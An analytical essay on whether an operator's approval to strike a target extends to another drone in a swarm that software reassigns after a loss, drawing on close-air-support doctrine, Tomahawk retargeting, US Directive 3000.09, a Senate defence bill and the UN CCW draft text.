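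Cherevko (2025) writes in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* that the operator gives a command to attack once the target is located, but does not specify when the operator gives it. An operator who gives the command beforehand, to take effect when the scout drone finds something, is approving an area, while one who waits until the scout has found the target is approving that target. *Drone Swarms Go to War* supports the second version, since it describes an operator who orders strikes on targets marked in the scout's video and can abort the mission. On that account, the zone only limits where the drones search, and the operator decides separately whether to attack.

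There is no public account of Swarmer's drones losing a bomber between the order and the strike. The closest is the company's report that its drones adapt to changes, such as the low battery Cherevko mentions. The software times each bomber's attack according to its battery, munitions and distance from the target. If one of two bombers disappeared, the other could probably carry on without formal reassignment, and an approval for the target would cover its strike.

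*Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that the bombers keep attacking until they detect that the target has been destroyed. This amounts to the open-target reading, with software deciding when to close the target. Kupriienko told Defense One (2025) that the group can send back visual confirmation of the damage. An operator could therefore make the decision instead of the software.

Losing the scout could be worse than losing a bomber. The operator selects the target in the scout's video. Without that video, two bombers might still have a valid approval, but nobody could check who was in the trench. It is not publicly known whether a bomber can take over the scout's work.

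Requiring re-approval would also cause delay. The operator can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, a limit that *Drone Swarms Go to War* links to avoiding enemy interference. If a loss occurs at a random moment, the next chance to transmit is 30 seconds away on average. A bomber flying at an assumed 15 metres a second covers 450 metres in that time. The same limit applies to an order to abort.

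### The Swedish test

In January 2026 a small drone over a Swedish test range detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped explosives on it. According to InternetUA, people had set the parameters and pressed a button to start the exercise, and a standby pilot did not need to intervene. The drone also relied on a map drawn by people (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*). In effect, people approved an attack on whatever the drone ranked highest within the limits they had set, not on the engineering vehicle in particular.

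The software came from a Swedish company, Scaleout Systems, whose *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a formula that gives each detected object a weighted score and updates the ranking during the flight. If a higher-priority target comes into view, the drone can react without the operator. A single drone can therefore change targets even when no drone has been lost, and an approval broad enough to allow that would also allow a surviving drone to take over a lost drone's target.

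The test used a single aircraft, so there is no public information about how this system would handle a loss. Scaleout describes handing off targets between drones as part of a "logical next step". The drone's record of detections can already be shared with other drones, immediately if there is a radio link and later if there is not. A surviving drone could therefore receive a sighting that is several minutes old.

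When the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and looks again. An area approval allows it to attack any vehicle of the right type that it finds there, but a target approval covers only the original vehicle, and an inherited position may not be precise enough to identify it. Scaleout reports errors of 0.5 to 5 per cent in estimates from single images. If those are percentages of the distance, the error could reach 15 metres at a range of 300 metres. Averaging over many images reduced the error to one or two metres. A surviving drone with time for only one good look could therefore attack the wrong one of two neighbouring radars.

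Accounts of the test differ on the drone and the target. Scaleout says the drone was the Airolit S1 and lists launcher, command and radar vehicles as the target types, while InternetUA says it was BAE Systems' ALMA and the target was an engineering vehicle. Scaleout emphasises that the drone can work without a network connection, but InternetUA reports that the link stayed open throughout the exercise. Someone could therefore probably have been asked to approve the vehicle during the test, although the system is meant for missions where nobody can be reached for approval.

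### The cost of a broad approval

Broad approvals carry over easily when the swarm reassigns targets because they specify less about each strike. With three drones, approving three drone-target pairings allows three possible strikes, while approving the same three targets for any drone allows nine. Approving a battery of eight vehicles allows 24, some on vehicles that nobody has examined. If the operator approves an area, nobody can count the possible strikes in advance.

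A broader approval can still be the better choice. If the gun crew shoots down drone 1 and jamming then cuts the link, an operator who approved only pairings has left the radar working, and the radar may help the enemy shoot down the next aircraft. An operator who considers the possible strikes calmly before launch may also judge them better than one who has ten seconds to answer a prompt. And a broad approval can rest on good information. Permission to attack any warship in an empty stretch of sea for twenty minutes may put fewer civilians at risk than one approved pairing beside an apartment block.

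A fast attack does not always need a broad approval, however. Pasika, a system made by the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, lets drones fly to an area and circle there until they are told to strike targets the operator has identified. If a drone is shot down on the way, the operator has not yet approved a strike, so there is no approval to carry over. A Ukrainian operator quoted in *Stronger together* has found Pasika highly effective against massed assaults that might have been too fast to stop with individual drones. But the drones have to survive while they circle, which would be difficult near a radar defended by guns.

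Broad approvals also depend on the software recognising targets correctly. In June 2026, the Pentagon tested whether drones in its Swarm Forge competition could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white civilian Chevrolet pickups parked outside the designated operating area. According to InternetUA, a defence official thought the drones were relying on earlier training to recognise white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert. Human commanders rejected the proposals. If they had approved "military vehicles in this area" in advance and let the drones choose the targets, only the software's own checks could have prevented a strike on the pickups.

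## When a clearance given to human crews covers a second attack

Air forces had to decide how much one clearance covers long before drone swarms existed. In close air support, aircraft attack enemy forces near friendly troops, and a controller tells each crew when it may release weapons. The controller can clear one attack at a time or several at once, so rules already exist for a second aircraft that attacks a target the first failed to hit.

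NATO's *ATP-3.3.2.2* (2022), which governs the training of these joint terminal attack controllers, requires them to hold a certificate, and under it forward observers are not qualified to do the job. A qualified person must therefore still decide whether to clear an attack, however much the clearance covers.

### Three types of control

The American rules are in Joint Publication 3-09.3, *Close Air Support*, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy* still listed in March 2025. Earlier editions, which are public, define three types of control.

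Under type 1, the controller clears each attack separately and must see both the attacking aircraft and the target. The controller can check that the crew is lining up on the right object by watching where the aircraft is pointing before saying "cleared hot".

Under type 2, the controller also clears each attack separately, but either the controller cannot see the aircraft or the target when the weapon is released, or the crew cannot see the target. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Aviation Employment Considerations*, a course text for new officers, gives as examples night missions, bad weather, high-altitude attacks and weapons launched from a distance. Success then depends on accurate and timely targeting data.

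Under type 3 control, the controller says "cleared to engage", which permits several attacks within one engagement, subject to stated restrictions such as an area, a time limit, a direction of attack or a particular set of targets. The crew then chooses when to attack, and reports when it starts and finishes. The controller does not have to see the aircraft or the target, but monitors the radio and can stop the attacks. "Engagement" here means the whole series of attacks, so one engagement may include several in the narrower sense of one weapon used against one target.

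| Type of control | What the controller must see | What one clearance covers | Does drone 1's clearance cover drone 2 at the radar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | The aircraft and the target | One attack | No |
| Type 2 | Neither, if conditions prevent it | One attack | No |
| Type 3 | Neither | Several attacks within the restrictions | Yes, if the clearance went to the whole group and drone 2 keeps to the restrictions |

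An operator who watches three drones on a screen is closest to a type 2 controller. If the operator clears drone 1 to attack the radar and a gun crew shoots it down, that clearance does not extend to drone 2, which needs its own. If the operator instead gives all three drones a type 3 clearance to attack the air-defence battery's vehicles from the north until 15:00, drone 2 can attack the radar and drone 3 can attack the launcher without further clearance.

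The restrictions still apply after the loss. If drone 2 is east of the radar when it receives its new target, it has to fly round to the north before it dives. If the detour would take it past 15:00, the clearance will expire before the attack and the operator has to give another.

American forces used type 3 control heavily during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Under this type, controllers cleared aircraft to drop within a certain area for a set time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Armed Overwatch*. Crews on close air support and kill-box missions struck 15,592 aim points, or 79 per cent of the air attack effort, much of it under type 3 control. These figures don't measure civilian harm, but commanders plainly accepted the practice on a large scale.

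### Approval to strike and clearance to release

Before it attacks, a crew may need both approval to strike the target and a separate clearance from a controller to release its weapons. Brady (2020), a US major, describes a scene based on a real strike during Operation Inherent Resolve, the American-led campaign against Islamic State. A controller tells a crew "we've got approval to strike the convoy you found". The controller then specifies type 2 control, single bombs 30 seconds apart and an attack from the north, and tells the crew to expect weapons clearance on the final approach.

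If the crew had to turn back, another aircraft would need its own clearance to release its weapons, but nobody would necessarily have to decide again that the convoy was a suitable target.

The operator in the three-drone example approved the strike on the radar and cleared the release at the same time. If these had been separate decisions, the approval to strike could have remained valid after drone 1 was lost, even though the clearance to release did not. The operator would then only have to decide whether drone 2 may make this particular attack, which would be easier to do in ten seconds. That decision alone would not be enough if drone 2 had a larger warhead than the operator assumed when approving the strike.

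Brady tells the story to argue that the US military misapplies close air support procedures when it uses them far from its own soldiers. The procedures are meant to stop aircraft from attacking friendly troops by mistake, but the nearest friendly troops were 40 kilometres away, so there was no risk of hitting them.

This weakens type 3 control as a precedent for drone swarms. A controller may choose type 3 mainly because the risk to friendly troops is low. A valley without friendly troops can still be full of civilians, so an operator who uses the procedure for drones has to add restrictions to protect them, such as a minimum distance from the village.

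### Re-attacks, new aircraft and aborts

When an aircraft misses, the crew can ask to attack again or the controller can order it to. The controller can pass on a correction, such as "50 metres further east", without repeating the whole briefing if the rest still applies. But under types 1 and 2, the crew needs to hear "cleared hot" again before it releases anything. Under type 3, it can attack again without asking, as long as it stays within the restrictions.

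A re-attack normally involves the same aircraft, whose crew has already been briefed and whose weapons the controller already knows. Drone 2's strike on the radar looks like a re-attack to the operator because the target and its location are the same, but a different aircraft is making it.

A new aircraft must go through more steps. Its crew checks in with the controller and reports its position, its weapons and how long it can stay. The controller then briefs the crew on the target, its location and elevation, the nearest friendly troops and any restrictions. The crew reads back the most important items so the controller can catch mistakes.

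Aircraft often work in a flight, a small group under one leader. A type 3 clearance can cover the whole flight, and its members can then attack within the restrictions. If the enemy shoots down one aircraft, another in the same flight can attack the target under the same clearance. A different flight that arrives later has to check in and get its own. By this standard, the original approval would probably still cover drone 2, because it was part of the group from the start and the operator knew what it carried. A replacement drone launched after the loss would be more like a new flight, even if the software added it to the group automatically.

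A change of weapon can also require the ground commander's consent. If friendly troops are within a certain distance of the target, called "danger close", the commander has to accept the risk before the attack goes ahead. That distance depends on the weapon. Suppose it is 150 metres for drone 1's warhead and 250 metres for drone 2's, and friendly troops are 200 metres from the radar. The commander has to accept the risk before drone 2 attacks, although drone 1 needed no such acceptance. This requirement still applies under a type 3 clearance, and the controller can't waive it. A change of attacker matters here because of its effect on the people nearby, and approval for a swarm should ideally work the same way. However, the rule covers friendly troops, and civilians near the target have no commander to accept the risk for them.

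The controller can stop an attack by calling "abort" three times over the radio, for example if the aircraft is lining up on the wrong target or friendly troops are in danger. The controller can do this under all three types of control. The crew can also break off for its own reasons.

If the radio link fails, however, a crew under type 1 or 2 has no clearance and must not release, while a crew under type 3 already has a clearance that the controller can no longer withdraw. A time limit then has to partly replace the controller's ability to abort. A clearance that expires after five minutes limits how long the drones can keep attacking without supervision, but one that lasts until nightfall hardly does.

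### Redirecting a missile in flight

For drone 2, the reassignment is a change of target in flight, from the launcher to the radar. The US Navy's Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile already allows this. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, says Block IV entered service in 2004 and lists the ability to communicate and be redirected among its improvements over earlier versions. In 2020 the Navy began upgrading Block IV missiles to Block V, which has better communications.

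Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* describes a test that the manufacturer announced in October 2015. A missile launched from a destroyer took a reconnaissance photograph and changed targets in flight when ordered to. It also sent fleet headquarters a satellite image for assessing battle damage, then circled awaiting further instructions. The test was meant to show that strike controllers at several fleet headquarters could redirect several missiles at the same time. Researchers have also studied this task in experiments with operators.

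The strike controllers send the order, but the authority for it comes from higher up. DOT&E describes the Tomahawk as a weapon that the joint force commander employs, with control after launch as one function of its command system. The commander presumably decides how far to delegate a change of target. Public accounts of the missile do not specify who must authorise the change or which checks that person must repeat.

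The checks needed before redirecting a missile depend on where the new target comes from. Controllers can send a Block IV missile to an alternate target programmed before launch or to an entirely new one, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Raytheon to prepare upgrading ship-launched Tomahawk Block IV cruise missiles*. Planners can examine an alternate target in advance, including whether the warhead suits it and who lives nearby, so that the controller mainly has to find out whether anything has changed. Nobody has done this work for a new target. In US doctrine, a target that comes up too late for normal planning goes through dynamic targeting, in which staff locate and identify it, choose a weapon, check restrictions and the collateral damage estimate, and obtain approval. Redirecting a missile in flight to such a target should require the same steps.

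The radar was on the operator's list, but it is an alternate target for drone 2 only if someone considered using drone 2 against it before launch. If the operator checked the radar only with drone 1 in mind, the checks that depend on the weapon still have to be done for drone 2.

People also have far more time to retarget a Tomahawk. At an assumed speed of 880 kilometres an hour, it takes nearly two hours to fly its full range of about 900 nautical miles (1,670 kilometres), whereas Orchestrike's missiles may change targets about 20 seconds before impact. More importantly, a person orders the Tomahawk to change targets, while in the swarm the software does. The Tomahawk is therefore a good precedent for retargeting a weapon after launch, but not for letting software choose when to do it.

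### Drone 2 and a second pilot

Type 3 control is the closest precedent for approval carrying over, because it allows a second attacker to strike without a new clearance. But the controller gives that clearance to people. A second pilot has heard the briefing, can usually see the target area, can refuse to attack and is accountable for releasing the weapon. Drone 2 resembles the pilot more in some of these respects than in others.

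The briefing is the easiest to replace. Software can store the target's coordinates, the permitted direction and the time limit, which removes the risk of a pilot mishearing them. But a pilot also learns the reason for a restriction. If the controller forbids attacks from the south because of a school, a pilot who sees children walking north will understand that the restriction no longer protects them. Unless a designer anticipated this problem, Drone 2 will keep to the permitted direction and may fly straight over them.

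The crew's ability to see the target area matters more under type 3 than under type 2, because the type 3 controller may not look at the target before each attack. Under type 2, a crew may release a weapon on coordinates without seeing the target, but a controller clears each attack individually. Drone 2 has a camera, but its software also has to interpret the picture correctly, and in the Swarm Forge tests some drones proposed attacking civilian pickups.

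Pilots and drones differ most in their ability to refuse an attack. Designers can program a drone to abort under certain conditions, for example if the image doesn't match the stored target or the time limit has passed. A pilot can also hold fire for a reason nobody thought of beforehand, such as a crowd gathering around a radar whose crew has just surrendered. An operator who gives drone 2 a type 3 clearance therefore has to foresee more of these reasons than a controller clearing a pilot does, and include them in the restrictions.

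Drone 2 cannot take responsibility for an attack as a pilot can. A captain quoted in a National Guard article explains that a controller normally takes some of the responsibility for an attack, and that the pilot takes all of it in an emergency when no controller is available. With no pilot on board, the pilot's responsibility has to go to someone else, most obviously the operator or the commander who set the terms. The clearance could still carry over to a second attack, but the person who clears the group needs to know that no one after them will share the decision.

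### The guided-missile reply

A cruise missile can't understand a briefing, refuse an order or be held responsible for an attack, yet armed forces lawfully launch such missiles under clearances given beforehand. If a valid clearance required these abilities, which a pilot has, all those launches would be improper. So the lack of a pilot in drone 2 is not enough reason on its own to require re-approval.

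The reply is sound, but it may support carry-over less than its proponents want. Planners put a good deal of work into matching a cruise missile with its target before launch. According to The War Zone's *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent*, most such missiles have a single target or a small set of alternates, and abort if what their sensors detect doesn't match. The clearance doesn't need a pilot's judgment because people have already judged whether that missile should strike those targets. An operator would have done something similar by examining all nine possible strikes by three drones on three targets, but not by examining only the three original pairings.

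Some anti-ship missiles are more like a swarm. They can search for several types of target and choose one according to parameters set before launch, so no person selects the final target. According to The War Zone, armed forces use them for highly specific purposes under rigid conditions.

These practices support letting one clearance cover several attacks, including an attack by drone 2 after drone 1 is lost, if someone has set explicit restrictions and drone 2 can keep to them. But an operator who approved three pairings and said nothing about losses gave the equivalent of three separate type 2 clearances, so drone 2 would need a new clearance before it struck the radar.

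## Whether the operator or the swarm selected the target

The argument that the operator's approval covers drone 2's strike on the radar is stronger when based on US weapons policy than on close air support. The policy classifies weapons by who selects the target. The operator selected the radar before launch and the software changed only which drone would hit it, so on this view a person selected the target.

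The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets out this policy for armed drones and most guided munitions. Five of its definitions are relevant to whether the operator or the swarm selected the target.

| Term | Meaning in the directive | In the three-drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement | The operator marks the radar as something to strike |
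| Semi-autonomous weapon system | A weapon intended, once activated, to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | Drones that may strike only the radar, the launcher and the truck |
| Autonomous weapon system | A weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Drones that may look for air-defence vehicles and strike what they find |
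| Specific target group | A discrete group, such as a particular tank formation or flotilla; a class or type of target does not count | "The vehicles of that battery" counts, but "air-defence vehicles" does not |
| Unintended engagement | Force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow | A strike on a civilian pickup, or one on the radar that does far more harm nearby than the commander accepted |

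The directive also allows a semi-autonomous weapon's software to find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritise selected targets, time the shot and guide the weapon at the end of its flight. The operator must keep control over the decision to select targets.

### The argument for carry-over

From these definitions, the argument runs as follows:

1. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.
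2. The operator selected every target open to the surviving drones.
3. Moving a drone from one selected target to another is prioritising or timing, which the definition leaves to software.

So nobody makes a new selection when drone 2 turns towards the radar, and the operator's decision still stands. The directive doesn't mention swarms, so this is an inference from its wording.

The first premise is true almost by definition, which limits what it can prove. The drones are semi-autonomous only if their software never selects a target, and the dispute is over whether it does so after a loss. If reassigning a target counts as selecting one, the drones were autonomous all along and the premise doesn't apply to them. The label also depends on what the drones' users intend, and a drone meant to strike only the radar can still misread an image and hit something else. The argument therefore rests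 on the other two premises.

### What the operator selected

The definition of target selection refers to a target and an engagement, but not to a weapon, route or time. An operator who approves an attack by drone 1 on the radar has identified the radar for engagement. On this reading, approving a pairing of drone and target includes selecting the target, and that selection can still hold if the drone is lost.

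But operators often select a target only under certain conditions. Suppose the operator noticed the hut near the radar and agreed to the strike only because drone 1, which had the smallest warhead in the group, would carry it out. If asked whether they had selected the radar as a target, the operator would probably answer "with drone 1, yes". An operator might also select the launcher only while it stays on the open road, or the truck only if the radar is already out of action.

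The condition in such a decision may be part of the selection, so that once drone 1 is gone, the radar is no longer a selected target, and a swarm that attacks it anyway has selected it. Or the operator may have selected the radar unconditionally and separately limited how the drones may attack it. The second reading fits the directive better, because the directive defines target selection without conditions and covers limits on engagements in another paragraph. Under either reading, drone 2 should not strike with a larger warhead until the operator agrees. Under the first, a swarm that strikes without that agreement has also acted as an autonomous weapon, which normally needs much more senior approval before the military may field it.

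The premise can also fail because of how the software stores its targets. Software that points out potential targets to an operator must keep a record of objects that nobody has selected. Suppose the drones have also spotted a command vehicle worth 8 on the scale of the earlier example, and drone 3 would have an 80 per cent chance of destroying it, against 50 per cent for drone 2. After the loss of drone 1, the best plan using only selected targets scores 11.2. Sending drone 2 to the radar and drone 3 to the command vehicle scores 13.4. Software that runs the calculation over every recorded object will choose the second plan, and drone 3 will attack a vehicle that no operator selected. To keep the premise true, a designer has to exclude unselected objects from the calculation, which lowers the score in this example by 2.2.

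A group is harder to define as a target than a single object. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm at a particular tank formation, which aircraft had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, even within its assigned search area. Doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgment.

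Losing a drone makes this problem more likely. If drone 1 was assigned the formation's lead tank and drone 2 replaces drone 1 ten minutes later, the tanks have had ten more minutes to disperse or mix with another unit. Limiting the search to the original area doesn't solve the problem, because "any tank in this area" describes a type of target and the directive excludes types. Drone 2 would have to recognise the original tanks, for instance by following them continuously on camera.

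A broad approval, such as permission to strike air-defence vehicles in the valley until 15:00, survives the loss of a drone more easily than any other kind. But the operator who gives it hasn't selected an individual target or a specific target group, so drones that use it are operating as autonomous weapons. Three senior Pentagon officials would have to approve such a weapon before formal development, and three before fielding, unless it falls under one of a few exceptions, such as defending a manned base against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. Regional commanders may not use semi-autonomous drones in this way without specific approval, so an operator can't make reassignment easier just by widening the permission.

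### Whether changing the drone counts as prioritising

Prioritising selected targets normally means deciding which to attack first. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields. If the drones lost the radio signal, they could still identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision. A drone prioritises when it flies past one parked bomber to hit a more valuable one in the same group, but this doesn't involve swapping one drone for another.

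Reassignment also involves choosing a weapon, which is separate from ranking the targets or timing the strike, although the time of the strike changes too. In the formula from the earlier section, the values rank the targets, while the kill probabilities are used to match drones to them. Ranking the radar first doesn't determine which surviving drone should attack it. The swarm assigns drone 2 because it is more likely than drone 3 to destroy the radar. US forces treat the choice of weapon as a separate step when they deal with a target that comes up at short notice.

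Calling reassignment "prioritising" therefore stretches the word, but the weapon probably remains semi-autonomous if its software moves drones only among selected targets. The directive's list of permitted functions is explicitly incomplete, and its main condition is that the operator keeps control over which targets to select. It has no matching condition about which weapon goes to which target.

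This conclusion is harder to defend when few drones survive. If the operator selected ten targets for ten drones and two drones remain, the software chooses which two targets to strike out of 45 possible pairs. That is selecting in the everyday sense, but not by the directive's definition, because the operator had already identified all ten targets for engagement. The directive also does not limit how many targets an operator can select, so a long list and a few drones can leave most of the practical choice to the software.

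Reassignment raises a different problem for munitions that lock on to a target after launch. These count as semi-autonomous if their users follow procedures to make it as likely as possible that only selected targets lie within the "acquisition basket", the area the seeker covers when it switches on. Those procedures depend on the munition's direction and time of arrival. Suppose drone 1, arriving from the north, would have detected only the selected radar. Drone 2 replaces it but arrives from the east, where it also detects a second radar that nobody selected. The software has sent drone 2 to a selected target, but the precaution that kept the choice with the operator no longer works. Reassignment can therefore lead drone 2 to select the second radar by accident, unless it can tell the two radars apart or flies round to approach from the north.

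### Limits that apply to both kinds of weapon

The approval may not carry over even if the swarm stays semi-autonomous. The classification mainly determines which reviews a weapon needs before the military may develop and field it. Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) covers what happens during an engagement, for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires testing, training and procedures that give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that commanders and operators intend. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input" before continuing.

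Suppose the operator intends every strike to come from the north and finish before 15:00. The table shows how the two tests can give different results.

| What the swarm proposes after the loss | Did an operator select the target? | Is the strike within the intended limits? | Result under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 2 strikes the radar from the north at 14:50 | Yes | Yes | The strike may go ahead |
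| Drone 2 strikes the radar from the north at 15:10 | Yes | No | The drone must stop or ask |
| Drone 3, fielded as semi-autonomous, strikes an unselected command vehicle from the north at 14:50 | No | Yes on time and direction | The weapon may not be used this way |
| Drone 3, fielded as autonomous, does the same under an area approval | No | Yes | The strike may go ahead, if the weapon has the required approvals |

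The paragraph refers to what commanders and operators intend, which can be narrower than what they enter into the software. If the operator paired drone 1 with the radar because of its small warhead, the choice of drone was an intended constraint, and drone 2 has to stop or ask the operator. If the software proposed the pairings and the operator accepted them without caring which drone went where, drone 2 may continue. The screen could look identical in both cases. Applying US policy therefore depends on why the operator approved the pairing, and the software can take that reason into account only if somebody recorded it.

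The directive's limits apply to drone 2 whether it continues an engagement or begins a new one. The directive doesn't define an engagement. If the word refers to the whole swarm's attack on the radar, drone 2 continues it. If it refers to one drone's strike, as "continuing" might suggest, drone 1's engagement ended when the gun crew shot that drone down, and drone 2 begins another, which must itself fit what the operator intended.

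The definition of an unintended engagement supports the same conclusion. It includes strikes on the intended target that cause too much collateral damage, so selecting the radar doesn't make every strike on it intended.

The directive's rule on modified weapons offers a useful parallel. When engineers modify an autonomous weapon that senior officials have already approved, the approval still covers it unless the changes are large enough to take it outside what the officials reviewed. The changes that count include new algorithms, missions, operating environments, types of target and expected enemy countermeasures. The rule applies to designs rather than strikes, but an operator's approval could sensibly have a similar scope, which would cover a swap between identical drones but not a switch to a much larger warhead.

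The directive requires the screen and controls to be easy for trained operators to understand, for instance by making clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take itself. A screen that showed three approved pairings without showing that the software might change them would meet this requirement poorly. It would also weaken the argument that approval carries over to a reassigned target, because an operator who didn't know that drone 2 might attack the radar can hardly have intended it to.

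### Losing the link

The 2012 version of the directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to make sure that a weapon with a degraded or broken communications link would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version replaced that text and has no such sentence. It mentions jamming and degraded communications only in its definition of "failure", as possible causes.

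Removing the sentence changes less than it seems to. Users must still intend a semi-autonomous weapon to strike only targets an operator has selected, whether or not it has a communications link. A drone designed to choose its own targets once jamming starts has an autonomous mode and normally needs the senior review. However, the directive no longer contains an explicit design requirement for the situation in which a drone is most likely to be lost. The remaining general duty to reduce failures and their consequences is looser than a ban, because under the directive it means bringing unintended engagements down to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives.

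The old rule barred attacks on targets that nobody had selected. It would probably have made no difference for drone 2 and the radar, because the operator had selected the radar, but it would have stopped drone 3 from attacking the command vehicle.

Comments at the time also suggest that the revision was modest. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, described "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the directive inadequate but agreed that it did not radically change the original. It would be a mistake to read the missing sentence as new permission for drones to pick targets when they lose contact.

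The paragraph on limits becomes stricter when a drone has no communications link. Normally, a drone that can't stay within the intended limits can either stop or ask the operator. If jamming prevents it from asking, it has to stop. Drone 2 may therefore strike the radar without contact at 14:50 but not at 15:10.

### The overdue update

These rules may soon change. The White House memorandum NSPM-11, dated 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. The deadline was therefore 3 September. In mid-August the Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the January 2023 version unchanged. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*,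 a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua on a Washington Post investigation. None appears to have come out since.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS in June that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the directive maintains this (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that Just Security notes Washington has deliberately left open. It does not use the phrase "in the loop". Even if the official's statement were policy, someone would still have to decide whether changing drone 2's target is a critical operational decision.

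The Pentagon could remove much of the doubt by adding a sentence to the updated directive specifying whether an operator selects a target for one weapon or for the whole group. It could also specify how long a scattered formation remains a specific target group, a clarification Just Security has called for. Military projects would still have to follow the directive, however. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports a congressional watchdog's finding that, by officials' own account, some military AI projects do not closely follow the department's guidelines.

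The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone efforts together, and aims for it to begin operating by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that guidance on setting it up was due to reach the armed forces by 4 December. More detailed rules for swarms might come from the new command, but the reported plans do not address target reassignment.

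### The Senate's defence bill

Congress may put part of the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The draft largely endorses autonomous weapons but would require appropriate human judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require that operators be able to supervise the system, to intervene or terminate, and to take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind target selection. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June.

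Records would help settle disputes about reassigned strikes by showing investigators what data the software had when it moved drone 2, and whether it treated drone 1 as lost after three missed messages or thirty. But the argument for carry-over could weaken this safeguard, because if moving drone 2 to the radar is not target selection, a manufacturer could claim that the duty to record target selection doesn't cover the move. Congress could prevent this by requiring a record whenever the software changes a drone's target.

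The committee's draft would also create a database of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A swarm that tried to attack an unselected vehicle, and stopped only because the operator aborted, would clearly belong in it. A surviving drone that hit a selected target with the wrong warhead would be less likely to be reported, unless somebody counted that as unintended behaviour.

The bill's reported requirements for supervision and manual control do not require the operator to approve the strike again after the target changes. An operator who sees drone 2 turn has a chance to take over the controls and stop the strike, but the drone does not have to wait. The bill would therefore allow the military to use a swarm that reassigns targets first and informs the operator afterwards.

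### The UN draft text

A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft as of that December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weaponry and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

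The phrase about a combination supports the case that the operator's approval carries over, because the whole swarm could count as one weapon system with the three drones as its parts. Replacing drone 1 with drone 2 would then be a change within the system the operator had already launched at the radar. The directive leaves this open, since it refers to the Pentagon's military dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system".

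The word "select" is less helpful because the draft covers only a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage" targets, all by itself. A swarm with two surviving drones that picks two targets from a list of ten does select them in the ordinary sense. But a government could argue that the operator identified the targets when compiling the list, so the swarm falls outside the definition. Another could reply that drone 2 has to identify the radar again with its own camera before it dives. The draft and the directive both work best when either a person or a machine makes the whole choice, but in a reassigned strike each makes part of it.

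The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a United Nations meeting. On the last day of talks, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed from the text, 谭 reports. One would have required people to review AI-identified military targets before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), also based on the Washington Post's investigation, mentions the same deletion. Other deleted passages called for systems to behave predictably and reliably.

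Of the provisions these reports made public, the one on reviewing targets comes closest to a rule on reassignment. It would clearly have applied to the command vehicle that drone 3 found for itself. It would have had less effect on the radar strike, because the operator had chosen the radar and the software chose only the drone to attack it. A requirement for predictable behaviour might have mattered more to drone 2's strike. An operator who couldn't predict which targets the surviving drones would attack, or with what weapons, would have had grounds to object to the design.

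According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the text's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Under that reading, a swarm could reassign targets without further human approval. That does not by itself make any particular reassignment acceptable, since an operator can set limits before launch without controlling the drones constantly.

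### Where states and the Red Cross stand

The text is not binding, and the CCW's review conference in November 2026 did not start treaty negotiations. The meeting ended early on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status remains open. Russia refused the word "negotiate" and objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The expert group will keep working until 2028 and recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

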